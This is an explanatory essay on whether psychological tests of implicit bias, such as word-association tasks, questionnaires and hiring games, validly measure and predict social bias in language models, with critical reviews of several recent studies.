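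A low reliability figure can mean either that the scores are noisy or that the respondents hardly differ. If every model scored exactly 1.00 every time, the variance between models would be zero, and so would the reliability, even though the scores never changed. Similarly, a spelling test on which the whole class gets full marks every week gives consistent results but doesn't show which children spell better. Oldenhof and colleagues' word test may have come close to this, since most scores were at the maximum. Researchers therefore need to report both variances for readers to know why a reliability figure is low.

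### Can a test be consistent for the wrong reason?

A questionnaire can give consistent results because respondents tend to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the question is. Psychologists call this tendency a response bias, and it has nothing to do with bias against social groups.

To detect it, psychologists write items that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into two formulas. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, they estimate

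trait = 3 + (average on "worry" items − average on "cool" items) ÷ 2

response bias = (average on "worry" items + average on "cool" items) ÷ 2 − 3

A respondent who averages 5 on the first kind of item and 1 on the second has a trait score of 5 and no response bias. A respondent who averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a response bias of 1.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with existing answers from 20,993 people. People who agreed more with items describing a trait tended to agree less with items describing its opposite, with correlations between −.69 and −.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between .61 and .81. For example, models that agreed more with statements about worrying also tended to agree more with statements about keeping cool. Response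 bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

The researchers then added 24 measures of risk-taking, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. On tests where all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, the models' internal consistency was between .85 and .96, higher than the IAT's average. On tests with an even mix of regular and reversed items, it fell to around zero. Across all 29 tests, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average agreement between items was −.95 for models and −.41 for people. The models had looked consistent mainly because tests with few reversed items could not distinguish a trait from a habit of answering high or low.

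Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are artifacts of the tests and not properties of the models. This goes a little too far, because they also found that each model's response bias was fairly stable within the same kind of test. The questionnaires therefore did measure a property of the models, but mostly not personality. The percentages also describe differences between models, so if developers had trained all their models to be equally agreeable, response bias would dominate even if every model had the trait. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which counts against this explanation for the group as a whole. But 46 of the 56 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the ten commercial models had about half as much response bias on average, though still more than the average person.

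The study covered personality and risk, so its percentages do not apply directly to tests of social bias. A sexism questionnaire in which agreement always counts as sexist would have the same weakness. The word test is better protected because its two lists work like opposite items. If a model prefers to write "Ben" whatever the word, it will follow the stereotype on the career words and go against it on the family words. Dividing by the length of each list would make these cancel out, giving a score of 0.

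The two do not cancel in the equation that Bai and colleagues used. They seem to have added a small constant to each denominator, so a model that wrote "Ben" after all fourteen words would score about 0 + 7/14 − 1 = −0.5. It would appear to have a moderate bias against the stereotype even though it had not distinguished between the lists.

### What does an average over prompts describe?

Researchers who use the word test average over dozens or thousands of prompts, and the reliability formula shows that this can recover a stable signal from noisy responses. However, averaging removes only the differences among the prompts included.

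Suppose half of the 0.06 variance in the earlier example comes from rewording the prompt within one format, such as the word list. The other half arises because some models score higher on word lists and others score higher when writing stories. Averaging twelve word lists reduces the first half from 0.03 to 0.0025 but does not reduce the second half. If the researcher repeats the study with twelve new word lists, the reliability will be 0.05 ÷ 0.0525 = 0.95, which looks excellent. As a measure of a general tendency that also appears in stories, the same average has a reliability of only 0.02 ÷ 0.0525 = 0.38.

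Röttger and colleagues recommend making "local rather than global claims" for this kind of reason. An example of a local claim is that GPT-4 averaged 0.76 when it sorted English career and family words between "male" and "female" in spring 2024. The claim that GPT-4 has an implicit bias about gender and careers is much broader, and testing more word lists of the same kind would do little to support it.

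The average also leaves out how much the responses vary. A model that scores 0.5 on every prompt has the same average as one that scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the other half. Someone who sends the second model a single prompt will get a response that is either free of the stereotype or fully stereotyped.

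## What besides prejudice could produce the same scores?

Even if GPT-4 sorted the same words the same way every time, something other than a bias against a group could produce its score. The model might be reproducing a stereotype it has learned about, or responding to an ordinary meaning of a word like "black". Psychologists have had a similar argument about the IAT, which depends on a distinction that one of them drew before the test existed.

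### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

In 1989, the psychologist Patricia Devine asked White students to describe the cultural stereotype of Black Americans. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about racial prejudice listed much the same things as students who scored low. In a second experiment, she flashed words connected with the stereotype too briefly for people to identify them, then had them rate a man who behaved ambiguously. People shown more of these words rated him as more hostile, regardless of their level of prejudice. High- and low-prejudice students differed only when they wrote down their own thoughts about Black people anonymously. Devine concluded that nearly everyone learns their society's stereotypes, and that less prejudiced people reject them.

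Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock applied this distinction to the IAT in 2004. They argued that a high score may show that someone knows what their culture says about Black people, not that they dislike Black people. In their title, they asked whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the test. Jackson had said how much it pained him to hear footsteps behind him, think of robbery, and feel relieved to see that the person was White. The stereotype affected his feelings, but it seems wrong to call him prejudiced against Black people.

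In the same year, Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tried to separate the two in an experiment. They replaced the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like", and stopped telling participants when they made an error. White participants showed less racial bias on this version, and on other topics its scores agreed better with people's stated attitudes. We would expect both results if the original test picks up associations that people do not regard as their own. But the new labels also prompt people to consult their opinions, so the test may have measured those opinions more directly.

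The test's defenders dispute that prejudice requires endorsement. Arkes and Tetlock had described an implicit attitude as one that a person endorses at some level. Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No place for nostalgia in science*, reply that endorsing something means approving of it openly, so endorsement is a feature of explicit attitudes and indirect tests do not measure it. They also deny that calling a result "mere association" rules out implicit prejudice.

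This reply depends partly on how prejudice is defined. If prejudice doesn't require endorsement, Jackson may have been prejudiced, but the term no longer means what most people take it to mean. Still, an association can do harm even if no one endorses it. A manager who rejects the stereotype but is slightly quicker to suspect a Black employee of theft treats that employee unfairly.

### Can a model know a stereotype without endorsing it?

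A language model has something like knowledge of stereotypes, since it can describe them when asked. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model without stereotypical associations, because such a model might be unable to recognize a stereotype in a text.

Jessica Hullman writes in her blog post about their study that we probably want a model to associate yoga more with women than with men, because more women do it in Western countries. We may also want it to reflect that men have historically worked outside the home more often. She doubts that developers can remove the offensive correlations without affecting the rest. Post-training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of prompts, but the change may not carry over to others. If she is right, we should expect stereotyped word lists from any model that has learned a lot about the world, and we don't need prejudice to explain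 them.

Endorsement is harder to define for a language model. GPT-4's disagreement with "women are bad at managing people" resembles the rejection that Devine found in less prejudiced students, but it may only be a product of post-training. If the disagreement counts as GPT-4's own view, GPT-4 knows the stereotype and rejects it. If it doesn't, it is unclear what would, and we have no better reason to treat the word lists as evidence of what GPT-4 really believes.

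It would be more practical to test whether a model uses a stereotype when the task does not call for it. In addition to the ordinary test, researchers could ask the model for the name that most people would expect after each word. In a separate prompt, they could say that Julia and Ben are equally likely to be connected with every word, and ask the model to pair them on that basis. The ordinary score would mostly reflect learned information about people's expectations if the model's ordinary lists resembled those from the first prompt and it sorted evenly under the second, provided the first lists followed the stereotype. If the lists stayed stereotyped under the second prompt too, that information alone would be a poor explanation.

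### Sorting a list neatly

The Julia and Ben prompt doesn't say how to sort the words, but its two topics and two names suggest an obvious way to do it. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics, meaning features of an experiment that let participants work out what the researcher expects. A model may also have learned about the IAT from its training text, since Claude named the test in some of the reasoning that Lee and Lai collected.

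A model that sorts by topic must still match each topic with a name, and a very weak association could determine the match. The model also generates the list in order, so its earlier pairings become part of the input and affect the later ones. In the race list that Bai and colleagues published, GPT-4 first paired "marvelous" with "white", and the other 15 pairings may partly have continued that pattern. A single weak association could therefore produce a perfect score if the model then followed it consistently.

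To test this, researchers could replace Julia with a second man, such as Paul. If the model still gave all the home words to one man and all the work words to the other, gender could not explain the neat division. They could also send one word at a time, with a prompt like "Write either Julia or Ben after this word: salary". The model would then have no list to divide and no earlier answers to match, so the average over many prompts would better measure the strength of the association.

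In the original study, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own responses for bias, and it largely failed to find any. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 did not detect that the test was about stereotypes. A model that had detected this might be expected to do better at the review, but writing a response and reviewing one are different tasks.

Researchers could address the lack of a neutral answer by letting the model write "either". But this option might hint that they are checking for bias, so they should also offer it in a test about flowers and insects. If a model wrote "either" after "wedding" but still put "flower" after "lovely", it would be treating the social pairing differently, perhaps because of post-training. If it wrote "either" after every word in both tests, it might just be choosing the safest option. Researchers would also need a new way of scoring, because the current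 equation doesn't account for neutral answers.

### What else the labels could mean

The word test found a strong bias against "black" but little or none against surnames. The strong result may partly reflect phrases like "black market" and "black mood", which would exaggerate the bias. The surnames could hide bias, since the examples Bai and colleagues give are Johnson for Black people and Miller for White people, and a great many White Americans are called Johnson.

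Researchers could compare the scores for "Black person" and "White person" with the scores for "black car" and "white car". If the scores matched, the result for people would be weak evidence of racial prejudice. "Dark" and "light" need a similar check, with labels such as "dark room" and "light room".

First names can be a stronger signal of race, but they may also suggest social class. For their hiring task, Bai and colleagues adapted materials from a well-known study of employers that compared names like Emily and Greg with names like Lakisha and Jamal. A reader may guess from "Lakisha" how much money or education her parents had. A prompt could control for class by saying that both candidates' parents are surgeons, or that both candidates' parents are cleaners. If the gap disappeared in both cases, the model had probably been guessing class from the names. The original decision still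 wouldn't be fair to Lakisha, but we would explain it differently.

Writers also leave out some labels more often than others. English speakers are more likely to write "female CEO" than "male CEO", because many readers assume that a CEO is a man. Linguists call the group that writers leave unstated "unmarked", and the difference "markedness". In American text, White people are often the unmarked group.

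This may explain a strange result that Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues report in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026). They inserted the names of six racial groups into sentences such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." Ten models they had trained for the task then classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. On one set of sentences, most of the models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than average. On two of the three sets, all ten were less likely than average to mistake a sentence about White people for a positive one. Sentences about African Americans often produced similar errors. Models prompted without the extra training showed broadly the same pattern.

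Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models appear biased against White people because phrases like "a White cartoonist" are unusual in the training text, which leads the models to misread them. They present this as a conjecture, and confirming it would probably require training a new model on text that labels every group consistently. Another possibility is that people who do write "White" are often writing about racial conflict, so the word appears in more negative text.

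Markedness of this kind can't easily explain why GPT-4 put the positive words with "white", because the error in these experiments goes the other way. It may matter more for other labels, such as "abled" and "disabled", a pair on which GPT-4 got the maximum score. "Abled" is much rarer than "disabled", which also describes switched-off accounts and alarms.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO". In the word test, researchers could compare "person" with "White person", and then with "Black person". If the model assigned the positive words to "person" both times, adding any racial label would have an effect, and only the difference between the two scores could be due to the race named.

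Something similar may happen in people. Skeptic's *Are You An Unconscious Racist?* describes research that concluded the IAT measures how much a word stands out, not how people feel about the group. Negative words attract more attention, so a person might find it easy to use the same key for them and a group that also stands out. When the researchers corrected for this, the apparent prejudice faded.

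### Do different measures agree?

If a score reflects a real association and not a quirk of one prompt, other measures of that association should agree with it. Psychologists call such agreement convergent evidence. For example, Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word-test scores correlated with scores based on word vectors at 0.36 when compared by prompt and 0.72 when compared by stereotype. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, 13% and 52%.

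The researchers had no access to GPT-4's vectors, so they used two separate OpenAI embedding models instead. They also tested a version of Llama 3, whose internal vectors were available. In that model, the two measures agreed across stereotypes but not across individual prompts.

This is decent evidence that the word test picks up associations that other language models share. But it does little to rule out explanations based on the meanings of the labels, because both measures used the same words. If "black" is close to "awful" because of phrases like "black mood" and "black market", both scores will rise.

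In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues compared the response times of 802,070 people on the gender and career IAT with the distances between words in 675 versions of 25 language models. The strongest correlation was .659, for a version of Llama 2, and the average for large language models was .459. These figures use the absolute value of each correlation, because the direction that indicated a good fit differed between models. A high figure therefore does not always mean that people were faster when the model placed two words closer together.

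Much simpler models also did well. The best model on another measure of fit represents each word with just 100 numbers and was trained on film and television subtitles. Hardly anyone would say it has an attitude towards women, so a model can match human response times without having one.

In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) compared people and models on the same task, which avoids the problem of comparing word-test scores with response times. They built free-association networks for people, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, like those in their later study of quick and deliberate thinking. They placed "activation" on a word such as "woman". At each step, half of it stayed where it was and the rest flowed to neighbouring words. If more activation reached "compassionate" from "woman" than from "man", the network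 contained the stereotype that women are more compassionate.

All four networks contained gender stereotypes, and they were strongest in the human network. In that network, "African" had more negative associations than the other ethnic labels, and the same pattern appeared in the models to varying degrees. Associations with colour are unlikely to explain this result, because "African" is not a colour word, but frequent reports of war and famine in Africa could.

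The networks differed for other groups. "Muslim" had fairly negative associations for people but more positive ones for all three models. People's associations hardly differed between sexual orientations. The models' associations differed more, often in favour of gay and lesbian people. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected in training. Models also favoured gay people on the word test. I think this agreement is better convergent evidence than the comparison with vectors, because the two tasks have less in common.

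The political results depended on how the researchers adjusted the numbers for well-connected words. Under one common method, the human network linked Republicans with anger and fear and Democrats with joy and trust. Under another, it linked Republicans more strongly with all eight emotions. Abramski and colleagues preferred the first because it fitted a theory that opposite emotions should attach to opposite parties. That may be the right choice, but they cannot use the fit as evidence that the method works.

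### Does the score also track things it shouldn't?

A test of gender bias should correlate strongly with other measures of gender bias and only weakly with tests of unrelated things. Psychologists call the weak correlations discriminant evidence. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for both patterns at once by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each. They called the resulting table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

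Suppose researchers test 50 models for two associations, one between gender and careers and one between flowers and pleasant things. They measure each association with word lists, and again by counting words in stories that the models write. These are invented results:

| | Gender, lists | Flowers, lists | Gender, stories | Flowers, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, lists | (.90) | | | |
| Flowers, lists | .75 | (.88) | | |
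| Gender, stories | .30 | .20 | (.84) | |
| Flowers, stories | .18 | .33 | .60 | (.82) |

The reliabilities, shown in brackets, all look good. But the two gender measures correlate at only .30, while gender and flowers on word lists correlate at .75. A model's gender score on word lists therefore predicts how it sorts flowers better than it predicts how it writes about women. The lists are probably measuring something about the method, such as how neatly a model sorts words. The case for a gender association would be much stronger if the two correlations were reversed.

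This problem may already affect the real scores. Larger models tended to score higher on the word test, but Bai and colleagues found that bias in the decision test seemed unrelated to size. They suggest that larger models may have kept associations that post-training erased from smaller ones, because larger models can handle more complex representations. But larger models may also be better at following the sorting instructions, which would raise their scores on almost any list with two clear topics.

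Agreement also means little if the other measure is bad. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) describes an earlier measure that, in a simple case, adds the association between "scientist" and "man" to the association between "scientist" and "woman" when it should subtract one from the other. A model that links scientists strongly and equally with both would therefore look very biased.

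Bommasani and Liang also examined eight methods for removing bias from word vectors. Every method reduced bias on the measure it targeted, but seven increased it on Bommasani and Liang's measure. Because measures disagreed in this way and no earlier one had passed rigorous tests, they decided that they could not use agreement with earlier measures to validate theirs.

### Defining bias before measuring it

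Social scientists usually deal with such problems by saying what they want to measure before they choose a test. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this approach to research on algorithmic fairness in 2021. They ask for evidence that a measurement procedure matches the construct it is meant to measure, such as fairness.

Wallach and colleagues applied a similar framework to generative AI in 2025. Researchers first narrow a broad concept, which people use in different ways, to an explicit definition. They then build a test from that definition before collecting scores. Researchers studying implicit bias in models have often skipped the definition because they could copy an existing test, the IAT.

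Bommasani and Liang define social bias as the difference between the associations researchers observe and a reference, the associations that would count as unbiased. This definition makes the hidden choice of reference explicit. Suppose a model links "nurse" with women 90% of the time and with men 10% of the time. If the reference is an equal split, each figure differs from it by 0.4, and their measure adds the differences to get 0.8. If the reference is an invented country where 88% of nurses are women, the result is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

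The word test treats an equal split as unbiased. That is a reasonable standard for deciding who should lead a management workshop, but a poor one for estimating who does more yoga. Stating the standard lets readers see whether they disagree about the model or about the standard, though it doesn't settle which standard is right.

A definition can also make a test look better than it is. Bommasani and Liang conclude that their measure reflects the theory of bias well because its structure matches their definition, but that argument will persuade only people who accept the definition. They also test the measure in other ways, such as checking whether it tracks the proportions of men and women in different jobs.

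Their definition does not cover the word "implicit", and researchers who use it need to decide which alternative explanations it excludes. If an implicit bias is any association with a group that appears on an indirect test, knowing a stereotype is enough to have one, and only problems like the colour meaning of "black" make the score misleading. If it is a stereotype that a model uses when the task doesn't call for it, researchers also have to rule out mere knowledge of the stereotype and the effect of forcing a choice. If it must also be automatic, they need evidence about how the model produced the list.

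## Do the scores predict how models treat people?

A score that predicts how a model will treat people is useful even if researchers disagree about what it measures. A company that wants a model to screen job applications mostly needs to know whether a model that produces stereotyped word lists will also turn down qualified women. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people's IAT scores predict how they treat others, and the results suggest how much to expect from similar tests of models.

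### The human record

In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues pooled studies of race and ethnicity and found an average correlation of about .15 between IAT scores and measures of discrimination. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the more biased half on the IAT has about a 55% chance of being in the half that discriminates more, compared with 50% by chance. Simple questionnaires predicted discrimination about as well.

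Benedek Kurdi and colleagues published a larger analysis in 2019, covering 217 research reports and about 36,000 participants. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was lower, about .10, but it varied widely with study design. It was .37 in a small group of studies that used a standard IAT, had people choose between members of two groups, and closely matched the association to the behaviour. It was .02 in studies without these features. The IAT also provided a little information that questionnaires did not.

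The importance of a close match fits an older finding that attitudes predict behaviour best when both are equally specific. Morehouse and colleagues cite a study of reactions to a workplace dispute about a Black employee's hair. People's implicit attitudes towards Afrocentric hair predicted their reactions better than their general attitudes towards Black people did.

Measurement error partly explains the weak correlation between IAT scores and behaviour. If the IAT's reliability is .50, a true correlation of .21 will show up as .15, even if researchers measure the behaviour perfectly. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in 2015 that small correlations can matter when a bias affects a great many people. That may apply even more to a model that screens millions of applications. But the harm a small bias can do at that scale doesn't make a weak score any better at identifying the less biased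 model.

A correlation also doesn't show whether lowering the score would improve behaviour. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. Many procedures changed the scores, though usually only slightly. Changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain them. Most of the studies used a single short session, so they are weak evidence about what years of experience might do. Still, a developer who trains a model to divide its word lists evenly should check its decisions separately.

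### The strongest result for a model

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the LLM Word Association Test and then assign two people to two roles, as in the choice of workshops for Julia and Ben. They related the word score to the odds of a decision that disadvantaged the marginalized group:

ln(odds of a biased decision) = constant + 0.986 × word score

Raising the word score by one unit therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.986, or about 2.68. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 3.4. One unit is a big difference, since it separates an even split of the words from a perfectly stereotyped one. Suppose GPT-4 makes biased decisions 50% of the time when its word score is 0. The figure would then rise to about 60% at GPT-4's average score of 0.39, and to 73% at a score of 1. (Bai and colleagues write that the "chance" increases by 2.68, but this is only true of the odds. A 50% chance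 can't become 134%.)

This looks much stronger than the human record, but GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its word list was part of the input when it made the decision.

Bai and colleagues put the tasks in the same prompt so that they could treat each prompt as a separate individual. This links each list to a particular decision, which separate prompts would not do, but only through the text that the tasks share, including the list GPT-4 has just written. Suppose random sampling leads GPT-4 to write "Julia" after "management". It may then give her the management workshop because that is consistent with the list. This would count as a successful prediction in the analysis, even though GPT-4's general tendencies are the same in every prompt.

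Differences between topics could also contribute to the relationship between word scores and decisions. The analysis Bai and colleagues describe covers many stereotypes and uses the word score as its only predictor. If GPT-4's lists and decisions are both more biased about race than about religion, the overall relationship will be positive even if a more stereotyped list about race doesn't help predict the next decision about race. That relationship could still help researchers decide which topics to investigate, which is roughly how Bai and colleagues recommend using the test.

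The decisions also resemble the word test, so "wedding" and "management" may appear in the word list and again as workshop subjects. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that tests predict better when they resemble the decision, and Kurdi's results for people support this interpretation. But the more closely a test resembles the decision, the less reason there is to use it instead of testing the decision directly.

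Scores from word vectors also predicted GPT-4's decisions, though less well. These scores came from separate models, so they don't depend on which list GPT-4 happened to write. But they correlate with the lists, which may have influenced the decisions, so that influence could still explain the result. The comparison between models gives less support for the scores' ability to predict decisions, since the larger models wrote more stereotyped lists but did not make more biased decisions.

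### A test with separate prompts

A better study would test many models. Researchers would give each model the gender and career lists 50 times and average the scores. In separate conversations, they would ask the same model to make decisions that shared no names or words with the lists. For example, Laura and Mark run a charity, and the model has to choose who negotiates the lease and who organizes lunch for the volunteers. The researchers would then check whether models with higher word scores assigned lunch to Laura more often. They should also check whether the gender lists predicted these decisions better than lists about flowers and insects did, because the word score might mostly reflect how neatly a model sorts words of any kind.

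The main difficulty is that researchers would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3. In practice they would need more, because models from the same company are not independent.

A second experiment, using only one model, could measure how much seeing the word list affects the decision. The researchers would write the list themselves and insert it as though the model had produced it. In a randomly chosen half of the conversations, the list would give Julia the wedding words and Ben the office words, and in the other half it would do the reverse. If the model gave Julia the wedding workshop much more often after the first list, then seeing the list affects the decision and probably accounts for some of the 2.68. If the decisions were the same after both lists, this explanation would fail and the original result would look much stronger.

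### Do benchmarks pick the least biased model?

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard benchmark with longer, more realistic tasks. The benchmark gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities that the next word is male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). The study used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female.

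For the realistic tasks, each model wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do one of these jobs, short profiles of imaginary users of a product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. Lum and colleagues used the pronouns to classify each text as being about a man or a woman. They calculated three scores for the benchmark and for each task:

- Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares for each job, ignoring which is larger.
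- Skew is the average of the male share minus the female share.
- Stereotype is the average of the share that fits the job's usual gender minus the share that doesn't.

A model's neutrality, skew and stereotype scores can differ a lot. Suppose one model makes 90% of mechanics men and 90% of nurses women, while another makes 90% of people in both jobs men. Both score 0.8 on neutrality, but the first scores 0 on skew and 0.8 on stereotype, while the second scores 0.8 on skew and 0 on stereotype.

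Lum and colleagues tested nine models, but could run the benchmark on only seven, because they had no access to the word probabilities of GPT-4 and Mixtral. These are the correlations between the benchmark's ranking of the seven models and the ranking from each task:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
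| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Lum and colleagues used the benchmark to pick the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2, and the pick was right in three of nine comparisons, as many as we would expect from guessing. When they picked from all seven models, the pick was wrong in all nine. Guessing would get about one right on average, and none about a quarter of the time, so this result is also consistent with chance.

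The study is too small to show that the benchmark is useless. With seven models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues also treated the lowest score as the least biased, even when it was negative. On the skew measure, a model that made nearly every character a woman would therefore rank as less biased than a perfectly balanced one. Choosing the score closest to zero instead might have changed some of the picks.

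But a company that relied on the benchmark would need evidence that it works, and this study provides none. The realistic tasks also failed to predict each other, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. Gender bias in a model's bedtime stories was a poor guide to gender bias in its user profiles, which counts against the idea that a model has a single general level of gender bias. Lum and colleagues recommend testing each use separately. They warn that even their own tasks are not validated for practical decisions, and they did not study effects on readers.

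The benchmark is different from the word test, so the study doesn't directly show that word lists fail to predict behaviour. But both measure associations between gender and work in very short outputs, so the word test may not predict behaviour any better.

### When questionnaires point the wrong way

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tested 17 models with questionnaires designed for people. The sexism questionnaire includes hostile statements, for example that women seek power by controlling men, and benevolent ones that portray women as pure and in need of protection. The racism questionnaire includes the claim that Black people would be as well off as White people if they tried harder.

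The researchers compared these scores with behaviour in 16 of the models. To measure sexism, they had each model write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with the same ages and occupations, then counted words that earlier studies had linked to stereotypes, such as "leader" and "brilliant" for men and "warm" and "caring" for women. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black or White and were moving to one of ten American cities. They scored each neighbourhood on income, poverty, unemployment and similar measures, and calculated how much better the recommendations to White users were. These prompts stated the user's race, unlike those in studies that suggest it through dialect and then ask for decisions about jobs or crime.

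Models' scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires correlated negatively with the behaviour they should have predicted, even though the two scores correlated positively with each other (0.47), as they do in people. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their housing recommendations. A buyer who picked the model with the lowest questionnaire score might therefore have ended up with one of the more biased models.

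The researchers suggest that statements like "Women are too easily offended" trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter doesn't. If they are right, the questionnaires partly measure how well a developer has trained a model to reject offensive statements. Developers may give their larger models more of this training without changing how those models write letters or recommend neighbourhoods.

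The questionnaires are direct measures, so their failure to predict treatment does not count against indirect measures. It could even support the view that models have implicit biases, because it shows that models can reject prejudiced statements and still treat groups differently. But showing that an indirect test predicts this treatment any better would take another experiment. An obvious first step would be to run the word test on the same 16 models.

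The measure of sexism in letters is also flawed, because the published list of words associated with women includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Praising "her talent" adds one to the count, but praising "his talent" does not. Letters about women will therefore tend to look more stereotyped even if the descriptions are identical. This error varies with how often each model uses pronouns instead of names, so it could affect the ranking of the models. The housing measure avoids this problem and is closer to a real harm, since a family that follows the advice may end up in a poorer area.

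### Can conflicting results be useful?

Morehouse and colleagues think researchers should expect tests like these to give conflicting results. Their framework, EcoLevels, sorts tests of bias into three levels. Association tests measure links between concepts, such as "surgeon" and "man", that should persist across tasks. Tests of task-dependent decisions have the model make a specific judgment, such as which of two pupils needs help with maths. Tests of naturalistic output examine what a model writes when given the kind of request real users make, such as for a cover letter.

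Morehouse and colleagues illustrate the framework with 24 tests of gender bias. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models link occupations with gender. Twelve of the tests measure associations, and six remain after the researcher excludes sentence completion and tests that add personality traits. They suggest starting with two, the word test and a test of how models interpret pronouns. If the researcher instead wants to know whether models could disadvantage job candidates, seven tests of naturalistic output are relevant. The best matches have a model write interview answers or work with cover letters and résumés.

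The choice matters because the association tests have found strong gender bias, while some tests with cover letters and résumés found no significant bias. Morehouse and colleagues argue that such conflicts can reveal when an effect appears and disappears. For example, developers may have trained models to be fair when evaluating job applications but not when sorting lists of words.

This is a reasonable way to respond to conflicting results, but it can also protect a bad test, because whenever a score fails to predict behaviour, its defenders can say they have found another boundary condition. To avoid this, researchers need to predict where the bias will appear before testing for it. They could start with a résumé prompt that produces no bias and change one feature at a time, for instance by removing the candidates' qualifications or making the model choose between two people instead of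 scoring each alone. If the bias appeared only when the model had to choose, training on job applications would be a poor explanation of the original difference.

Morehouse and colleagues do make four predictions:

- For a given model, results should agree more within a level than between levels.
- Association tests should most closely match real statistics, such as the share of nurses who are women.
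- Results should vary more between models on topics that developers have targeted in post-training.
- Bias should be weaker for prominent groups, such as women and racial minorities, and in high-stakes areas such as hiring, especially in naturalistic output.

Existing results count somewhat against the last of these predictions. In the decision test by Bai and colleagues, race showed more bias than gender, religion or health, and hiring showed the strongest bias of the racial topics. But those decisions were artificial, and the prediction is mainly about realistic requests. In the study by Lum and colleagues, rankings of different models on three realistic tasks agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the benchmark. That result doesn't test the first prediction, which is about patterns within one model.

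A simpler alternative to the framework is to test a model on the job it will do. Morehouse and colleagues agree that this makes sense when the job is narrow. But they argue that people use language models for too many things to test every use, and that realistic tests cost more because the outputs are longer. These are good reasons to want a cheap test that generalizes, but they don't show that the word test does. Researchers could find out by checking its predictions on a few important tasks.

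### Biases that develop during use

All of these tests look for biases that a model has before it starts work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, studied biases that arise while a model makes decisions. They used a hiring game that psychologists had tried on people. The player advises the mayor of an imaginary city, whose inhabitants belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player chooses among four applicants for a job, one from each group, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

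The jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, for example, and janitors are low on both. Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly each group was spread across the classes:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread across the four classes. It is 2 if the jobs are divided equally among all four, 1 if they are divided equally between two, and 0 if they are all in one. Stratification therefore runs from 0 for a perfectly even city to 2 for one in which each group does only one kind of work. Fair random hiring scores above 0, because 40 hires are too few for the differences to even out.

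| Who made the hires | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The groups' names don't seem to explain this. In most cases, a group that got the doctors' jobs in one game could get quite different jobs in the next, and the same happened with human players. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent between games when it answered directly, so it may have had some preferences from the start. Newer and larger models mostly stratified more than their predecessors, although developers report that newer models do better on standard bias benchmarks. So a benchmark score could improve while this kind of bias gets worse.

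The models could have stratified hiring without believing that the groups were different. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, hiring another Tufa is a good strategy, and with a 90% success rate the player has little reason to try anyone else. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the models tried more combinations and stratified less, but most still stratified more than random hiring would. Making diversity an explicit goal in the prompt reduced stratification most reliably. Whatever the cause, a Weki who wanted to be a doctor would have had little chance in many of these cities.

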